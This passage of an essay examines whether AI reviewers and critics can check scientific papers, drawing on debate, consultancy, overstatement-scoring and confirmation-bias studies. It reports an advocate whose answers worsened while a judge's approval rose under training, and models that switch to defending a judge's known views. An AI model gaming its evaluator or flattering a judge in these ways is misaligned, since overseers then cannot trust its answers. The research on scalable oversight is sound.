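| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | The question and arguments, with an article hidden in three of nine tasks | A debater with the other answer, or nobody | An answer key | Instructions, with some selection of drafts |
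| Elasky and colleagues | The problem and the solution | A critic free to agree, or nobody | Hidden tests or an exact match | Instructions |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | The problem and the solution | A critic rewarded for winning, or nobody | The final answer, used only to measure results | Training on the judge's verdicts |
| Carro and colleagues | Two statements and arguments without sources | An advocate for the other statement, or nobody | Statements that the researchers wrote as true or false | Instructions |
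| Li and colleagues | The whole paper | Nobody | No key, only changes in score | Instructions to rewrite |
| Wang and colleagues | The whole paper, and in one test a reply | Nobody | No key, only changes in score | Instructions to rewrite or reply |
| Ordinary peer review | The whole paper, sometimes with code or data | Other reviewers, who may not object | Usually unknown at the time | Careers, funding and repeated submissions |

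For most of the advocates, the judge's verdict had no consequences. They were prompted to persuade the judge, and in some experiments a scoring model picked their best draft. The advocate learned from the judge's verdicts only in the mathematics training, where its answers got worse while the judge's approval kept rising.

Human authors are somewhere in between. Their careers depend on acceptance, but they get only a few reviews a year and can rarely tell which sentences affected their scores. Li and colleagues tested a mild form of learning from feedback by showing their rewriting models a review before the final rewrite. The resulting papers did not consistently score higher than papers rewritten twice without a review, and further passes brought smaller gains. But one review is much weaker pressure than training. A company that trained a writing assistant on an AI reviewer's scores would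 repeat the mathematics experiment, but without an answer key.

### Overselling is a matter of degree

A claim can go slightly or far beyond its evidence, whereas a program either passes its tests or fails them. Suppose a method improves accuracy on both datasets it was tested on. Saying that it "works well on tasks of this kind" goes somewhat beyond those results, and saying that it "solves the task" goes much further. If a judge has to call each claim right or wrong, neither answer fits the milder overstatement well.

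James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, tried to measure the degree of overstatement directly. Their system takes a claim from a paper's abstract or introduction, and one model searches the rest of the paper for the sentences, tables and figures that bear on it. A second model then gives the claim an overstatement score from 0, if the evidence fully supports it, to 1, if it clearly exceeds the evidence, and writes a short justification.

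To build the system, the researchers collected 872 machine-learning papers with public reviews, choosing only papers that every reviewer had given the same overall score. Eight language models, five of which could read images, picked out 10,641 claims and the evidence for each, settling disagreements by majority vote. In samples the researchers checked by hand, the models had identified claims correctly in over 98% of cases and evidence in over 91%.

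The eight models then scored each claim, first from the paper alone and then with each of its peer reviews added. James and colleagues kept all the scores instead of taking a vote, because reasonable readers can disagree about how far a claim goes. For testing, they used the average. The reviews mostly adjusted the models' initial scores, raising them by only 0.028 on average, and the scores with and without reviews had a correlation of 0.79.

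Finally, the researchers checked the automatic scores against human ratings. Two evaluators with PhD-level training each rated 30 claims on a five-point scale, and the researchers sorted the automatic scores into five equal bands for comparison. Agreement between the human and automatic ratings was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is encouraging, but the sample was small and the researchers drew it from the full range of scores. Two claims are easier to rank when they are far apart, so agreement might be lower on the moderately bold claims that fill most abstracts. The 0.62 would also be easier to interpret alongside a figure for how well the two evaluators agreed with each other.

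James and colleagues also trained smaller models to predict the averaged scores. They measured success with the concordance correlation coefficient, which penalises a scorer for being too harsh or too lenient as well as for putting claims in the wrong order. If *r* is the ordinary correlation between two sets of scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations and *m*₁ and *m*₂ their averages, then

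coefficient = 2*r**s*₁*s*₂ / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + (*m*₁ − *m*₂)²).

Suppose a scorer rates every claim exactly 0.2 below its target score, and the target scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the coefficient is 0.08/0.12, or about 0.67. The best trained model reached 0.58, up from 0.32 before training, and its predictions were off by 0.15 on average. Larger models without this training reached 0.49 at most. Other language models produced the target scores, so these results show that a small model can learn their shared opinion. The 60 human ratings are the only evidence linking that opinion to what people think.

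In the most relevant test, the researchers took one published paper, on how the numerical representations of sentences move during training, and changed only the wording of a claim. A version stating that the authors "formally prove" that these representations converge at a central point scored 0.85, because the paper had measurements and plots but no proof. A version stating that the representations move towards the centre scored 0.2, and one stating that "observations suggest" this is one of several processes scored 0.1.

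The score rose as the wording got bolder, whereas the AI reviewers in the framing experiments tended to reward bold wording, probably because the models were asked different questions. A reviewer asked for an overall score can treat a bold claim as a sign of an important paper, but a model asked whether the evidence supports the claim can't do so as easily. One paper with four hand-written claims is too little evidence to settle this, and the gap between 0.1 and 0.2 means little when the average error is 0.15.

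The system compares a claim with the paper's own evidence, so it cannot detect errors in that evidence or anything the author left out. It also does not reward ambition, because a claim with almost no content is easy to support. James and colleagues recommend treating a high score as a reason for a person to look more closely, not as grounds for rejection.

The results about critics apply better to reviewing if an editor turns the matter of degree into a yes-or-no question about specific wording. For example, "Do these two datasets support the word 'solves'?" has a clear answer, unlike "Is this paper sound?" Someone still has to decide how much one overstated word should count against an otherwise good paper, and judges in the debate experiments did not have to make that decision. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to work that a computer cannot check.

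### Assigned wrong answers

Fabien Roger argued in *Open consultancy* (2024) that assigning wrong answers to half of the consultants makes consultancy too easy for debate to beat, and that researchers should let consultants choose their side.

Suppose the best argument for the correct answer would convince a judge with probability 70%, and the best argument for the wrong answer with probability 50%. An advocate that is trained only to convince and can choose its side will learn to argue for the correct answer. If its side is assigned at random, it will argue for the wrong answer half the time. But the advocate's choice is only informative if the truth is easier to argue for. If the two probabilities were reversed, it would learn to choose the wrong answer.

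In the comments on the post, a researcher who had run consultancy experiments defended the even split. If an advocate is right 90% of the time, a judge who agrees with everything is right 90% of the time without supervising anything. Starting from 50% makes it easier to see how much the judge learns from the exchange. The researcher also thought a fair comparison would let the debaters choose their answers too.

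When Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy later that year, they accepted part of the objection, writing that ordinary consultancy is probably a weak baseline because it assigns advocates the right and wrong answers equally often. But their judge was about as easily convinced when an advocate had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one, so a developer who used the judge's verdicts as rewards could reinforce the advocate's mistakes.

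This reply matters more for reviewing than Roger's original proposal does. In that proposal, once training is over, the advocate's choice becomes the final answer and the judge is no longer used. At a journal, that would mean publishing whatever authors submitted. Kenton and colleagues kept the judge's verdict as the result, which fits reviewing better because a reviewer's job is to give a verdict.

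Experiments in which the advocate is right half the time also don't show how judges behave when they know the advocate is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be correct "most of the time, but not all of the time." They then spent about 20 minutes researching it online.

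GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After their research, participants were right 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. They would have done no worse by accepting every answer without any research. In an experiment with assigned answers, a judge who did that would be right only half the time, and the failure would be obvious. A reviewer at a journal with mostly sound submissions could defer to authors in the same way and still be right most of the time.

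The share of sound papers also determines how much an editor gains from a critic. Let *p* be that share, and let *a* and *b* again be the acceptance rates for sound and unsound work. Then

share of accepted papers that are unsound = (1 − *p*)*b* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose 70 of 100 papers are sound, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the sound papers and 60% of the unsound ones. The reviewer accepts 63 sound papers and 18 unsound ones, so 22% of the 81 accepted papers are unsound. If a critic lowers the two acceptance rates to 85% and 30%, the reviewer accepts an average of 59.5 sound papers and 9 unsound ones, and the unsound share of accepted papers falls to 13%.

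The critic keeps out nine unsound papers but also 3.5 sound ones. A drop of nine false positives per 100 verdicts is realistic for a good critic because it is within the range Elasky and colleagues measured in their three successful pairings.

With an even split of sound and unsound papers, the same critic would raise the reviewer's overall accuracy from 65% to 77.5%. With 70% sound papers, accuracy would rise from 75% to 80.5%, less than half the gain. If more than about 86% of papers were sound, the critic would cause more mistakes than it prevented. An editor might still want one if publishing an unsound paper does more harm than rejecting a sound one. But experiments with an even split will tend to make critics look more useful than they would be to a journal with mostly sound submissions.

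The example is optimistic in another way, because the 60% might come from tests with assigned wrong answers, which the judges in Kenton and colleagues' study caught more easily than an advocate's own errors. If the reviewer accepted 80% of unsound papers from sincere authors, 28% of its acceptances would be unsound before any critic was involved.

### Authors who believe what they claim

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested whether models argue better for what they believe. Several of its researchers later worked on the experiment on unfamiliar scientific claims. They asked four models 300 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. Each model answered each question five times, and its most common answer counted as its belief. They then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which every model gave a consistent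 answer.

The four models debated one another and served as lone consultants, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged them. All four were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. In consultancy, this held whether they chose the side or the researchers assigned it.

However, the arguments a debating model wrote against its own belief were rated higher in quality. The researchers had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare them with arguments the debating model had written for its belief. GPT-5-chat more often preferred the arguments against the belief, rating them clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the other side more. The researchers suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and produce a more elaborate case, as lying does in people, but they doubt how far the comparison holds.

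The judge's own opinions may explain the puzzle better. When the same question was repeated with different advocates, the judge chose the same side about 78% of the time in consultancy and about 85% in debate, so its prior view evidently had a large influence. If the four models and the judge tend to hold the same opinions, a model defending its own belief is usually arguing for something the judge already accepts, and could win with a weaker argument.

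An author who holds a common misconception would have the same advantage over an AI reviewer that had learned the misconception from the field's literature. Suppose most researchers regard two standard datasets as a sufficient test. The author who wrote "solves" would feel no need to defend that assumption, and the reviewer might never question it. But the questions in this experiment had no correct answers, so it cannot show that sincere advocates mislead judges more often than insincere ones.

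Belief and strategy are also hard to separate. Models rarely argued against their own beliefs unless the researchers described a judge with conflicting views, in which case they often chose to defend the judge's side. An author who learns what reviewers like may likewise choose bolder claims, and later come to believe them.

This is a reason for editors to compare claims with evidence instead of trying to detect dishonesty. An author who sincerely believes that a method "solves" a problem gives no sign of lying, but results on two datasets still don't support the claim.

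### What would play the part of a verified quotation

In the reading experiments, a program could confirm that a quoted passage appeared in the story. The closest equivalent for a paper is to confirm that a number in the abstract matches a number in a table, but the author wrote the table too. The story corresponds to the experiment behind the paper, which a reviewer seldom sees.

Code is the most practical substitute. If the author shares the program and data, a reviewer can run the program and check whether it reproduces the reported numbers. AI could make this more common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) points out that AI reviewers can inspect code and cross-check the literature, which human reviewers often don't have time to do. Reading the code can also show how the author tuned the method or which examples they excluded.

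Raw data would also let the reviewer try a different analysis. For instance, an average gain on a dataset might come entirely from a few easy examples, which a table of averages would not show. Even with both the code and the data, the reviewer might not learn about a third dataset on which the method failed, because the author can leave it out of both. Debaters could likewise leave unfavorable passages out of their verified quotations.

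Replication, in which other researchers repeat the experiment, is the strongest check, especially if they use new data. But it is expensive, and the result usually arrives long after the reviewer has given a verdict.

The wording of a claim determines which check is enough. If the data are genuine, running the code could largely confirm that a method "improves accuracy on both datasets we tried". A claim that it "solves" the problem would need tests beyond those two datasets, which might take another research team several months. An editor who cannot wait for a replication can ask the author to use the weaker wording.

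A reviewer who can check a claim may still miss the problem. After researching online, participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. A common explanation for the increase was that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it.

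GPT-4's suggestions on what to look up did not help either. For the questions it had got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Some participants worked through the suggestions, found that everything agreed with GPT-4 and stopped checking.

A reviewer who runs the author's code and reproduces the reported numbers could make the same mistake, because nobody had questioned those numbers. To test the claim that the method "solves" the problem, the reviewer would have to run the code on a case the author left out, where the claim could fail if it is overstated.

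### Concerns that do not change the verdict

A judge in a debate experiment only has to decide whether an answer is correct, so a judge who notices an error has little reason to accept the answer. A reviewer weighs a problem against the paper's other qualities and may decide it doesn't matter much. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that AI reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave the paper a score high enough for acceptance.

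This limits what a critic can achieve. Let *n* be the share of unsound papers in which the reviewer notices the problem, and *t* the share of those that it then rejects. If it rejects unsound papers for no other reason, the share it accepts is

*b* = 1 − *nt*.

The 60% in the earlier example could come from a reviewer that notices the problem in 80% of unsound papers and rejects half of those. A critic that made it notice the problem in all of them would lower *b* only to 50%. To lower *b* to 30%, the reviewer would have to reject at least 70% of the papers in which it notices a problem, however good the critic is.

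The critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues had an easier task than a critic of a paper has, because their verdict on a solution answered the judge's question. A critic of a paper might say that the evidence covers only two datasets, and the reviewer could add this to a list of weaknesses without lowering the score. To produce the benefit found in those experiments, the critic would probably have to say which claim fails and how much of the paper's value depends on it.

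Comparing final recommendations also misses much of what the reviews say. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* notes that two reviews can make the same recommendation while identifying entirely different problems. For that study, 45 scientists therefore spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in the *Nature* family of journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and well supported. Ratings like these can be used much like an answer key to check a reviewer's comments, but not its score.

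An editor who reads the comments can act on a concern that barely affected the score, but one who sorts hundreds of submissions by score will never see it. Before using the score, the editor could have the reviewer name the claim that each concern affects and score the paper again without that claim. If the "solves" paper still gets an 8 without the word "solves", the overstatement did not raise its score, but if it drops to a 5, the editor knows which claim to check.
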